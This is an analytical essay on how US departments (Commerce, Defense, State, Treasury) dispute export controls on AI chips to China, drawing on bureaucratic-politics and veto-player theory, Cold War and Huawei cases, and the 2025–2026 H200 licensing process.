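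Another of their criticisms, especially relevant to chip policy, is that officials can disagree because they have different goals or because they share a goal but hold different beliefs about how to reach it. For example, Commerce and Defense might both want the United States to keep its lead in AI. Commerce might believe that selling older chips will keep Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers, while Defense believes that the same sales will help China catch up. Better evidence could in principle end that dispute, but it would help much less if Commerce cared mainly about exports and Defense mainly about military advantage.

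Bendor and Hammond also rejected Allison's inference that organizations with simple routines behave in simple, predictable ways. In one of their examples, each number in a sequence is 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous number. Starting from 0.4, the sequence runs 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and never settles down, even though the rule is fixed and involves no chance.

Approval rates can also change because the applications change. Suppose BIS always refuses buyers who share an address with a firm on the Entity List. Its approval rate might rise in March and fall in April because different companies applied, with no dispute or change in policy. Swings in approvals are therefore poor evidence of bargaining. A change in the published standard for judging applications is better evidence that someone changed the policy.

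Dividing a task among several groups also has advantages that Allison underrated. If *n* groups work independently and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose each of the four departments has a 60 percent chance of noticing that a buyer is a front for the Chinese military. A single department would miss it 40 percent of the time, but all four would miss it only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent, of the time.

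The real benefit of shared review is probably smaller, because an omission from BIS's case file can mislead every reviewer. But shared review has some value even if it leads to more disagreement, and removing three of the reviewers to end the disagreements would lose that value.

### Do posts predict positions?

Other critics tested the link between an official's post and the government's policy. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, studied which kinds of ships and aircraft the US Navy chose, because one would expect officers to fight for their own branch in such decisions. His findings went against Model III. David Welch reviewed the wider evidence in 1992 and found only a weak link between officials' posts and their views.

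Hoyt (2000) counts both among the prominent critiques that preceded the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), which Allison wrote with the historian Philip Zelikow. The new edition renamed Model II "organizational behavior", but Bernstein concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revision still failed to explain the crisis or to resolve some of the original's conceptual problems.

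These findings weaken the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, though Rhodes studied rivalry inside one armed service, and departments with different legal duties may differ more. The departments could also disagree about chips for reasons that have little to do with their missions, such as their leaders' personal views. Their conflict might still cause policy reversals, but a president could end it by appointing people who agree with one another, without changing how the departments share authority. The historical record of departmental positions is therefore important for choosing a remedy.

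### Why more vetoes should mean fewer changes

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) offers a theory with far fewer parts. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. In this theory, how easily a policy can change depends on who the veto players are, what each prefers, and how united each is internally. Policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

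Tsebelis developed the theory to compare whole political systems, and his veto players were mostly presidents, parliamentary chambers and parties. He later gave an example from the European Union in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). Until 1987 its member governments in practice made laws by unanimity, so each held a veto. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, which requires a large majority but not unanimity. Hundreds of new laws followed, and within five years the governments had completed the single market. The voting rule probably wasn't the only cause, since the governments adopted it when they wanted a single market. Still, the case shows how much harder change can be when every participant can block it.

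The same reasoning applies to departments. If Commerce, State, Defense and Energy could each block a change in the chip rules, those rules should be hard to tighten or loosen. If one person decides, policy changes when that person changes their mind or a successor takes over. On this theory, frequent reversals suggest that few people have a veto.

Any of the four departments can delay a sale and demand attention from senior officials by objecting to a licence. None has a full veto, because a dispute can go up through the committees to the President. An objection works like a veto only until someone higher up settles the dispute.

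Tsebelis took no view on whether stability is good, since people who dislike the current policy will want a system that can change it quickly. In chip policy, a department with a veto can block an update as easily as a reversal, so a system that prevented every reversal might also stop BIS from closing a gap that smugglers had found.

### Four departments on one scale

An invented example shows how much the policy depends on the decision rule. In it, the strictness of export controls on AI chips runs from 0, where companies may sell to anyone abroad, to 100, where they may sell to no one. Commerce wants 30, State 55, Energy 65 and Defense 80. Each department prefers whichever option is closer to its own number.

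Suppose that all four must agree and that policy stands at 50. Commerce would refuse a move to 51, which is further from its preferred 30. The other three would refuse a move to 49. At every point from 30 to 80, at least one department would refuse any move, so no policy in that range can change. Outside that range, the departments can agree on a change. If policy stood at 10, for instance, all four would prefer 30.

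State and Energy make no difference under this rule, because any change that both Commerce and Defense accept will also suit a department whose preference lies between theirs. Tsebelis calls such a department "absorbed". If Treasury joined and wanted 60, nothing would change. If it wanted 95, the range in which policy is stuck would widen to 30 to 95.

If three votes are enough, policy is stuck anywhere from 55 to 65. At 60, for example, Energy and Defense would like a stricter policy, while Commerce and State would like a looser one, so neither pair has three votes. At 40, State, Energy and Defense would all vote to move to 60, and at 75, Commerce, State and Energy would. State and Energy now set the limits of the range in which policy is stuck, although they had no effect on it when all four departments had to agree.

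A three-vote rule can still produce a few reversals. Carefully chosen proposals could move policy from 30 up to 79, down to 52 and up again to 57. But each swing is smaller than the last, and once policy reaches 57, no proposal can win three votes.

Finally, suppose that one person decides policy and adopts the view of whichever department they currently favor. When they start favoring Defense over Commerce, policy jumps from 30 to 80. It can jump back a month later, even if no department has changed its position.

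| Decision rule | Range in which policy is stuck | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| All four departments must agree | 30 to 80 | Policy outside the range can move towards it |
| Three of the four must agree | 55 to 65 | Policy can swing, but the swings shrink and stop |
| One decider follows the favored department | None | Policy can jump between 30 and 80 any number of times |

In the last case, the departments' disagreement determines how far policy can jump, and the decider determines when it does. If all four departments wanted 55, the decider could change favorites every week without changing the policy. Disagreement can therefore contribute to reversals, but only if someone can take one department's side without the others' consent. A decider with strong personal views might also choose 20 or 95, and the departments' positions would then explain very little about the policy.

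The example leaves out that chip policy involves several questions at once, such as how to treat China and how to treat third countries, which can make voting less stable. Tsebelis describes three legislators who set two budgets by majority vote. Unless their preferred combinations lie on a straight line, some majority can always replace the current budgets with others. Four departments with a three-vote rule are more stable, because on two questions there is always at least one combination that no three of them would vote to change. With three questions, such a combination may not exist.

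### What happens when nobody decides

The default outcome can be a change in policy, though people often assume it is no change. Tsebelis mostly writes about the "status quo" but notes that "default solution" is the more general term. For chip controls, the default depends on which instrument officials are using.

| Undecided matter | Default outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | The exporter may not ship the chips | Strict |
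| Proposal to put a firm on the Entity List | Trade with the firm continues under the general rules | Permissive |
| Proposal for a new general rule | The old rule stands | As strict or permissive as the old rule |

A department that doesn't respond to a licence application counts by default as having no objection. Its silence therefore helps the exporter, but the sale can't go ahead while a dispute between departments leaves the application undecided.

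When departments deadlock over a rule, they may also end up with a policy that none of them chose, because an old rule's effect can change while its text stays the same. BIS left its main threshold at 4,800 as manufacturers released faster chips, so the threshold came to cover more of the products on sale. Over the same period, Chinese developers found they could rent powerful chips abroad, which made the controls easier to avoid.

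An old rule doesn't stay in effect by default if one agency can stop enforcing it, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion rule. When a measure has an end date, doing nothing can reverse it. BIS suspended its rule on companies owned by listed firms, but only for one year, after which the restrictions would return unless officials acted.

Defaults matter even when departments agree, because each department compares a proposed deal with what it would get by refusing. In a version of the four-department example, the departments can settle a case anywhere on the scale by attaching conditions, but all four must agree. An undecided licence counts as 100, since no chips leave the country. Defense wants 80, which is 20 points from 100, so it would rather have no decision than accept anything below 60. Any agreement must therefore be at 60 or above.

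While a listing is undecided, the list doesn't restrict the firm, so the default is 0. Commerce wants 30 and would refuse anything above 60, because that is further from 30 than 0 is. Any agreement must now be at 60 or below because the default has changed, even though the departments want the same things as before.

The default also affects which department can wait. Defense officials can be patient about licences because, if nobody decides, the result is 20 points from what they want and 70 points from what Commerce wants. Commerce officials can be patient about the Entity List, where the result without a decision is 30 points from their preference and 80 from Defense's.

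In a hypothetical case, Defense suspects a Chinese server maker of working for China's army, while Commerce regards it as an ordinary customer. An American company applies for a licence to sell the firm H200s. Defense proposes adding the firm to the Entity List and drafts a rule that would extend the controls to a weaker chip that currently needs no licence. The departments disagree on all three matters for the same reason, and they settle none of them. The firm gets no H200s, but it can go on buying the weaker chips. Because the deadlock blocks the licence, as Defense wanted, and the listing, as Commerce wanted, someone who looked at only one of them would wrongly think that one department had won the argument.

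## Whether departments always take the same side

Real departments sometimes change sides, unlike those in the invented example, where Commerce always preferred fairly permissive controls and Defense fairly strict ones. If preferences were fixed like that, anyone could predict a dispute over chips from the list of departments involved. Commerce and Defense mostly held these positions during the Cold War, but in January 2020 they swapped sides over Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2026 Treasury pressed for tighter controls after resisting them six years earlier.

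A department's position can come from its mission, its current head or its outside constituency. Law and the department's own traditions define its mission, so a position based on the mission should survive a change of secretary. A position based on the head's personal convictions or quarrels should change when someone else takes over. The outside constituency consists of those who lobby the department or whose support it needs, such as exporters, foreign governments and members of Congress. A position that depends on them should change when they want something else or press harder.

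A department's mission, head and constituency often favor the same side. Exporters, for example, want Commerce to do what its mission already inclines it to do, so a case in which Commerce favors a sale can't show whether its mission or its constituency matters more. Cases in which mission, head and constituency conflict are more useful for judging which has the most influence.

### Defense gains a voice

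In 1974, Congress gave Defense a formal role in reviewing exports to communist countries. *Public Law 93-365* (1974) required the Secretary of Defense to review exports to the Soviet Union, six Eastern European countries and any other country he named, if Defense money had helped to develop the goods or technology. If he judged that an export would significantly increase the receiving country's military capability, he had to recommend that the President refuse it. If the President disagreed, he had to send Congress a statement along with the Secretary's recommendation, and Congress then had 60 days in session to block the export. Later that year, an amendment to the main export control statute gave Defense a similar role in reviewing exports to communist countries.

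Section 10(g) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 kept Defense's role but described it less clearly. *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing*, a 1988 note in the Duke Law Journal, traces the trouble to a phrase that let Defense review exports to "any country to which exports are controlled for national security purposes". Both departments at first took this to mean communist countries, but read literally, it covered every country except Canada.

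In mid-1981 Defense began to claim the wider power to review exports to friendly countries, so that it could look for buyers there who might pass goods on to the Soviet bloc. Commerce protested, but in September it agreed to send Defense some applications for computer exports. The Senate voted in 1984 to write the wider power into the law, but the House refused because it feared that delays would hurt exporters. In January 1985 President Reagan issued a classified directive that let Defense review high-technology exports to 15 noncommunist destinations, and Congress left section 10(g) unchanged.

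Some senators assumed that each department would always lean the same way. In 1985 Congress created an export control office, now the Defense Technology Security Administration, inside the Defense Department. Senator Jake Garn hoped it would offset the "natural pro-trade bias inherent at the Commerce Department".

### Perle's Pentagon against Commerce

Richard Perle, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, led the Pentagon's side. He told a Senate committee in 1987 that the trade gained from looser controls was "minuscule" compared with the defense spending it forced on the United States. He also argued that the Pentagon gave the licensing process some independence from companies and foreign governments.

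Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige wanted looser controls. In January 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated the direct cost of the controls at about $9 billion a year and recommended a smaller role for Defense in reviewing licences. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Baldrige had accepted the panel's findings and announced that he would ease or drop most of his department's restrictions on high-technology sales. The piece predicted that Perle would appeal to the White House.

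The departments also judged applications differently. A 1986 GAO study, which the Duke note summarizes, covered 12 days of decisions and found that Commerce had overridden about two-thirds of Defense's recommendations to refuse a licence. Commerce officials looked for a specific problem with a sale, while Defense officials objected to shipments with certain general features, such as a buyer who dealt regularly with China. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same file, whatever they thought of each other or of the exporter. The sample is short, but this is good evidence that some of the conflict came from the departments' missions.

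Commerce and Defense fought over authority as well as strictness. In 1983 Commerce approved the sale of a powerful American computer to a South African company, and customs agents in West Germany narrowly stopped it from reaching Moscow. Agres (1985) reported in *Technology protection stirs inter-agency war* that a senior Defense official responded by saying the Pentagon would ask the President for full control over technology licences. Baldrige later accused Defense of running a "massive giveaway program", because the public could order its studies of nuclear weapons and chemical warfare from a government information service. Commerce was now demanding more secrecy than Defense, but Defense decided what to release. This fits Halperin's view that officials defend their authority as well as a policy.

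Commerce and Defense had a similar dispute in 1987, when Commerce stopped sending license applications to Defense if they involved Soviet-controlled companies in Western countries. Dow Jones' *Pentagon Faults Commerce for Licensing Shipments to Communist-Backed Firms* (1987) describes how Defense regained its review of these applications after the National Security Council intervened.

Neither department was united. Multinational Monitor's *Corporatists vs. Conservative* (1984) found hardliners in Commerce and State working with Defense to block technology sales to the Soviet Union. Within Defense, the main responsibility for reviewing licences moved from the research and engineering office to the new technology security office, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. A research office depends on healthy technology companies, so its officials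 may have given more weight to lost exports than officials whose whole job was to stop technology leaks. If so, Defense's position depended partly on which office led the licence reviews.

The general split between Commerce and Defense still outlasted the people who had led it. By 1989 Perle and Baldrige were gone and a new president was in office. Commerce then relaxed controls on sales of personal computers to the Soviet bloc, saying the machines were unexceptional and widely available. Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* reported that Defense objected publicly. Personal rivalry can't explain this later disagreement, but the departments' different missions can. Their constituencies can too, since computer makers still wanted to sell.

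### State and the sales to Iraq

State is harder to place on a scale from permissive to strict. Under the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, the Secretary of State could review any license application that came under foreign policy controls, and foreign policy can be a reason to allow a sale to one government and to block the same sale to another. In the early 1980s State chaired the group that coordinated policy on high-technology exports, and the National Academies attributed the group's slow work partly to State's reluctance to antagonize Western allies. William Root, a State official who had long worked on these exports, resigned over the Pentagon's domination of the field, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

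In the 1980s, State and Commerce both supported dual-use sales to Iraq, State for diplomatic reasons and Commerce for commercial ones. The Reagan administration wanted Iraq as a counterweight to Iran, which Iraq was fighting. The administration took Iraq off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1982 and restored diplomatic relations in 1984. Pentagon officials worried that Iraq would use the dual-use equipment in its missile and nuclear programs.

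Iraq was not a communist country, so section 10(g) gave Defense no clear right to see applications for exports there. Reagan's 1985 directive put Iraq among the 15 destinations for which Defense could review applications, but Commerce went on approving sales that Defense officials opposed. Defense did win a late dispute over high-temperature furnaces. Iraq said it needed them to make artificial limbs, but they could also have helped it make nuclear weapons. Commerce had told the American manufacturer that it did not need a licence. The White House stopped the shipment in July 1990, two weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

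Commerce and Defense took their usual sides on sales to Iraq. State's mission explains its support for the sales only if one also knows that the President wanted better relations with Baghdad. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the same mission gave State officials good reason to oppose such sales.

### Commerce and Defense swap sides over Huawei

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Goods made abroad needed a licence for sale to Huawei only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of their value. Commerce drafted a rule that would lower the limit to 10 percent for Huawei and count American parts of every kind. A $200 device made in Malaysia with $30 worth of controlled American chips, or 15 percent of its value, could be sold to Huawei without a licence under the existing rule but would need one under the draft.

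Other departments had until January 22, 2020 to comment. The Pentagon objected and Commerce withdrew the draft, according to Reuters' *New U.S. curb on Huawei in limbo amid pushback from Pentagon* (2020). Defense officials feared that American chip firms would lose revenue they needed for research, and that the United States would then lose its technological edge. Edwards (2020) reported that Defense Secretary Mark Esper, when asked about the dispute, spoke of sustaining these companies' supply chains. Treasury also pushed back, though the Benton Institute's *Pentagon Blocks Clampdown on Huawei Sales* suggests that it mainly wanted Secretary Steven Mnuchin to have a say first.

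William Reinsch, who worked on export controls in the Clinton administration, explained the Pentagon's reasoning in CSIS's *Walk the Line*. In the 1990s, weapons came to depend on chips and software that private companies developed mainly for civilian customers. Military orders were a small part of those companies' revenue, so William Perry, a senior Pentagon official who later became Secretary of Defense, concluded that the armed forces needed the companies to export. By this reasoning, an official who cares only about military advantage can oppose an export control. Reinsch shared Perry's view and wanted Defense to win, so his account is sympathetic.

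Lobbying may have mattered as well. ETCentric's *Pentagon Nixes Commerce Dept. Efforts to Rein in Huawei* (2020) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chip industry had made the same argument about research to government officials. The Pentagon could have adopted the argument because it was right about military advantage, because chip firms kept repeating it, or both.

Commerce's position is easier to explain, and it is the clearest case of a department's head deciding which side it takes. Reinsch thought that someone had persuaded the Secretary of Commerce to override BIS, which had no permanent leader. The Secretary went against American businesses, his department's main constituency, which opposed the draft. He also went against the department's usual reading of its mission, under which it would normally have objected to such a rule.

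Defense dropped its objection on February 14, about three weeks after the dispute became public, according to FreightWaves' *Defense Department ends opposition to proposed Huawei export restriction*. Its mission had not changed and Esper was still Secretary, but political pressure had grown. Three Republican senators, Tom Cotton, Ben Sasse and Marco Rubio, had written to Esper demanding an explanation. They said it was hard to imagine the Pentagon during the Cold War condoning American business with companies run by the KGB. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced new charges against Huawei, including racketeering, the day before Defense changed its position. Private arguments may also have swayed the Pentagon, but the timing suggests that Congress influenced its position more than the mission or the Secretary did.

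Commerce never adopted the 10 percent limit for Huawei. WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020) describes the rule Commerce announced that May against Huawei and its chip subsidiary. The rule covered certain products that foreign factories made with American technology or equipment, instead of counting American parts.

### The line-up in November 2026

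By late 2026 Commerce was back on the permissive side. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, described a White House meeting on November 5 about companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, all wanted export controls on the companies. Only Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted, and he warned President Trump that the controls would start a trade war with China.

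The account relies on six unnamed sources, and Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) also reported that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. State had also held up licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, so its strictness wasn't limited to one meeting.

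| Department | Disputes of the 1980s | Huawei, early 2020 | Suspected chip diversion, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Usually looser | Tighter | Looser |
| Defense | Tighter | Looser, until mid-February | Tighter |
| State | Divided, but looser on Iraq | No reported position | Tighter |
| Treasury | Tighter, through the Customs Service, which it then ran | Resisted tightening | Tighter |

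Treasury's change is good evidence that a department's head influences which side it takes. Mnuchin and Bessent both ran it under the same president but took opposite sides. The disputes were not identical, since the 2020 draft would have affected far more ordinary trade than controls on a few suspected smugglers. Bessent also had a personal rivalry with Lutnick, which *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) traced to the presidential transition, when both wanted to run Treasury. The rivalry may explain how hard Bessent pushed, but it can't explain why Rubio, Hegseth and Greer agreed with him.

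Rubio's record also suggests that a department's position depends on who leads it. As a senator in 2020, he attacked the Pentagon for resisting tighter controls on Huawei, and six years later, as Secretary of State, he wanted tighter controls. Before he led the department, State had sided with Commerce on Iraq and again in a 2021 vote on Honor, a phone maker that Huawei used to own. Rubio was also national security adviser, which complicates the comparison because anyone in that job might favor strict controls.

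Greer's position was unexpected given his office's mission. He would have had to handle a trade war with China, yet he rejected Lutnick's warning. According to one source, the officials who disagreed with Lutnick replied that China was already doing what he feared.

Commerce's position in 2026 is less informative, because its mission, Secretary and constituency all favored sales. Lutnick feared a trade war, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely convinced him that selling weaker chips kept China dependent on American suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also resisted the controls, but when officials at lower-level meetings raised one of the suspected companies, he told them the decision was Lutnick's. As in 2020, the Secretary's view mattered more than BIS's.

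A department's published rules are a poor guide to what its leaders want. On November 16, eleven days after the White House meeting, Commerce announced its new restrictions on chips for overseas data centers, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS credited the text to Treasury and the National Security Council, and Lutnick had just spent months resisting related measures, so the rule alone does not show that Commerce had become the strict department.

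### How far positions can be predicted

Commerce favored looser controls and Defense tighter ones in most of the Cold War licence disputes, over Iraq and in November 2026. The pattern did not hold for either department in January 2020. There are too few cases to calculate how often it holds, especially since journalists and congressional committees mostly report disputes and ignore the licences on which departments agreed. Still, it predicts these two departments' positions clearly better than chance.

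A department's mission is a much less reliable guide to its position in the case of State and Treasury. To predict State's position, one would need to know which foreign government would gain or lose from a measure and how much the President valued that government's goodwill. In both 2020 and 2026, knowing who was Secretary was more useful for predicting Treasury's position than knowing the department's mission.

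A department's mission should also predict its position better on routine licences than in cabinet disputes. Career officials review most applications, and GAO found in 1986 that they followed settled habits. Secretaries intervene in important cases and can reverse their department's usual position, as the Secretary of Commerce did in 2020. Mission is therefore least useful for predicting a department's position on the chip decisions that attract the most attention.

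Appointing secretaries who agree about China would therefore probably prevent many cabinet disputes. Disputes over ordinary licences would be harder to end that way, because the split between Commerce and Defense continued after both Perle and Baldrige had left.

A department's mission predicts the arguments its officials will use better than it predicts the side they will take. Pentagon officials will probably cite military advantage in the next dispute over AI chips, but Perle used that argument to oppose sales in 1987 and his successors used it to defend them in 2020.

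## How a department can delay an export licence

Department officials supporting or opposing a chip sale have to argue their case within a licensing procedure that should last no more than 90 days. Executive Order 12981, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), established the procedure. The order stays in force under any later export control statute that doesn't conflict with it, so it survived the 2018 Act. *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's current regulation on licence applications, contains almost the same steps and time limits.

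### From referral to the President

The 90 days begin when BIS enters an application in its licensing system. BIS's nine days come first, followed by the 30-day review by State, Defense and Energy. Each of those departments can tell BIS which types of application it doesn't need to see.

If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, which has members from all four. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its chair, who listens to the others and decides alone within 14 days. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, writes in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee* that the chair is a career civil servant who should act like a neutral judge and apply the existing rules. By long custom, a department that dislikes those rules should try to change them instead of fighting them one licence at a time. The committee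 decides by majority vote only in a few fields, such as commercial communications satellites. The 2018 Act added emerging and foundational technologies to those fields, but Kim wrote in 2021 that most cases still fell outside them.

A department that disagrees with the chair has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the level of assistant secretary vote. If it loses there, its head can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. If the department loses again, its head can write to the President.

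| Step | Who decides | Voting rule | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | None | 9 | 9 |
| Review by other departments | State, Defense and Energy make recommendations | None | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | Chair decides alone in most cases | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
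| Export Administration Review Board | Four Secretaries | Majority | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | President | None | 5 to appeal, no limit to decide | 90 or more |

An objection can add 51 days to the ordinary 39 before a case reaches the President. There is no deadline after that, and the exporter has no licence while waiting. In principle, a Secretary who wrote to the President could therefore block a sale for as long as the letter went unanswered.

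Each appeal needs a more senior official than the last. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in a Senate-confirmed post, can appeal the chair's decision, and only the head of a department can appeal further. A licensing officer at Defense who thinks a sale is dangerous can delay it for two weeks by recommending denial. To delay it longer, the officer has to persuade superiors that the sale is worth their time and a dispute with Commerce.

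The voting rules also favor the chair's decision. Four departments vote, and Kim explains that if the Advisory Committee splits two against two, the chair's decision stands. If the chair approves a sale of H200 chips and Defense appeals, Defense needs the votes of both State and Energy to win. If Energy sides with Defense but State sides with Commerce, the sale goes ahead. Ties were less likely in 1995, when the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had a fifth vote, but the government merged that agency into the State Department in 1999. The order has no rule for a tie at the Board.

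Commerce can also delay a licence by doing nothing. Another department's silence counts as having no objection, but if Commerce's licensing bureau, BIS, never refers an application, or never issues a licence that every department supports, the exporter keeps waiting. The exporter can't use Clinton's executive order to take BIS to court, because he wrote that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

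### Stopping the clock

Several kinds of waiting don't count towards the 90 days. A reviewing department has ten days from the referral to say what information is missing, and the time the exporter takes to supply it isn't counted. Under the order, the department can ask again if it still can't decide from the answers.

BIS or another department can also ask for a pre-licence check, in which officials find out whether the buyer is genuine and reliable. They must request the check within five days of deciding they need it and finish their analysis within five days of the result, but the check itself has no time limit. Consultations with other governments that an agreement requires also have no time limit. If the United States needs a foreign government's assurance about how a buyer will use the goods, the wait for a reply doesn't count towards the licensing deadline either. BIS and the exporter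 can also agree to a delay, for example while they negotiate conditions.

These pauses can last longer than the procedure itself. Suppose an American company applies to sell AI chips to a data center in Malaysia, and BIS refers the application on day 9. Defense promptly asks who will rent the chips, and the exporter needs 40 days to find out. Defense then asks for a check on the data center's owner, which takes 60 days. The departments' review ends on day 139, but only 39 of those days count officially. If Defense objects and appeals at every stage, the case reaches the President on day 190 without any official having missed a deadline.

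Reviewers often have good reasons for such questions. An official might ask who will rent the chips out of proper care, or in the hope that the buyer will give up. The length of a pause is therefore weak evidence about whether the departments disagree.

### How often departments disagree

The most detailed count comes from GAO, which reported in 1989 that Commerce and Defense had agreed on 90 percent of 10,380 licensing actions completed between June 1987 and June 1988. GAO also reported that Defense's advice had led Commerce to change or add restrictions to 36 percent of its initial decisions. The 36 percent appears to cover only proposed exports to the Soviet bloc and China, because GAO found that Defense had little influence on exports to other countries.

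The two figures can both be right if GAO counted agreement at the end of the process. A case in which Commerce planned to approve a sale, heard from Defense and added a condition would then count as agreement, even though the departments had started with different positions. The 90 percent figure would then overstate how often they agreed from the start. It also leaves out the applications that Commerce did not refer to Defense, which were most of them. In fiscal year 1988 Commerce referred only 10,804 of its 97,450 applications, or about 11 percent.

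Contrary to the usual pattern, Commerce refused 71 licences that Defense would have approved, either because Commerce feared that the buyer would pass the goods on or because Energy feared that the goods would help a nuclear program. The 1989 figures do not measure delay, and they predate the 1995 order, which let Defense review any application it wanted.

According to more recent figures from Kim, about 1 percent of applications went to the Operating Committee, departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions to the Advisory Committee, and cases rarely reached the Board. At those rates, the roughly 38,000 applications of 2023 would have led to about 380 formal disputes at the Operating Committee and 19 to 38 at the Advisory Committee. Kim had helped to run this system and was defending it against a proposal in Congress that would have let one department dominate it. But she saw the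 cases herself, and she acknowledges that new rules on Huawei and on military buyers had recently brought the committee many more of them.

The number of formal disputes can overstate real disagreement. In its June 2025 audit, GAO reported that officials in the reviewing departments had sometimes recommended denial to see more of the file. That recommendation sends the case to the Operating Committee, and BIS then shares more information with everyone. Energy officials said one reason for doing this is that BIS writes background reports on some foreign buyers but doesn't upload them to the system that other departments use for reviews, so Energy may not know that a report exists. GAO didn't count these recommendations. Kim's account suggests that discussion settles many disputes, since the vast majority of the chair's recent decisions matched the departments' unanimous advice.

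The same count can miss disagreements, because BIS may accept a condition to avoid a dispute, or an exporter may withdraw an application that is going badly. A department also does not always get what it won in committee. When BIS removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting Defense, Defense officials found out only because they were looking up old licences as precedents. BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to take such cases to the dispute procedure. GAO doubted that this would solve the problem, because the Operating Committee had already agreed to the conditions that BIS removed.

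Counting applications also gives a small order the same weight as a large one. One licence might cover a single laboratory instrument and another tens of thousands of AI chips. Even if departments formally dispute only 1 percent of applications, those could cover most of the computing power that exporters want to send to China.

### State and the H200 licences

After President Trump decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, sales still needed licences, and State, Defense and Energy reviewed the applications under the January 2026 rule. Officials who disliked the decision could no longer stop the policy, but they could influence which customers were approved and on what terms.

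The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* relayed a Financial Times report in February that the Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but the State Department was pressing for tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. Chinese customers had stopped placing orders until they knew whether Nvidia would get licences, and on what conditions. State's objection was therefore costing Nvidia business even though no one had refused a licence.

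Nvidia then contributed to the delay. According to Particle.news' *Nvidia's China H200 Exports Still Stalled as U.S. Presses Strict KYC Terms*, the government indicated that it would approve a sale to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, but Nvidia did not accept the terms, which included a "know your customer" requirement that a seller check who its buyers are. Nvidia replied that it was only an intermediary and that unworkable conditions would push Chinese buyers towards chips from other countries. Particle.news summarizes other outlets' reporting, so the details are less certain than the general picture. Any extra time Nvidia agreed to for these talks did not count towards the 90 days.

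State may not have missed any deadline. An application that BIS registered on January 15, the day it published the rule, would have reached the end of the departments' review on February 23. With an appeal at every stage and no pauses, it would have reached the President on April 15. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In those companies' cases, State could have resisted for at most about four months after the rule came out. It isn't clear whether State got the terms it wanted.

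On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 through May 2026. AsiaOne reported that the records list approvals for 879,000 chips, including AMD's equivalent of the H200. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million, so the approvals covered about a quarter of that number. The other 2.5 million could include refusals, applications still under review, and several requests to supply the same buyer.

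The approved chips included 272,000 for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the licences for security. The approvals show that Defense's published view of a company was not enough to block a sale. But the totals don't show whether Defense opposed these licences, asked for conditions or raised no objection.

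### From licences to shipments

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The records that the House committee released four months later are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

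By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing began approving deliveries one at a time in August. Buyers had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne.

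Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese policy is one likely cause, since chips had been piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. Another is political pressure in Washington, where Congress was moving to tighten export controls.

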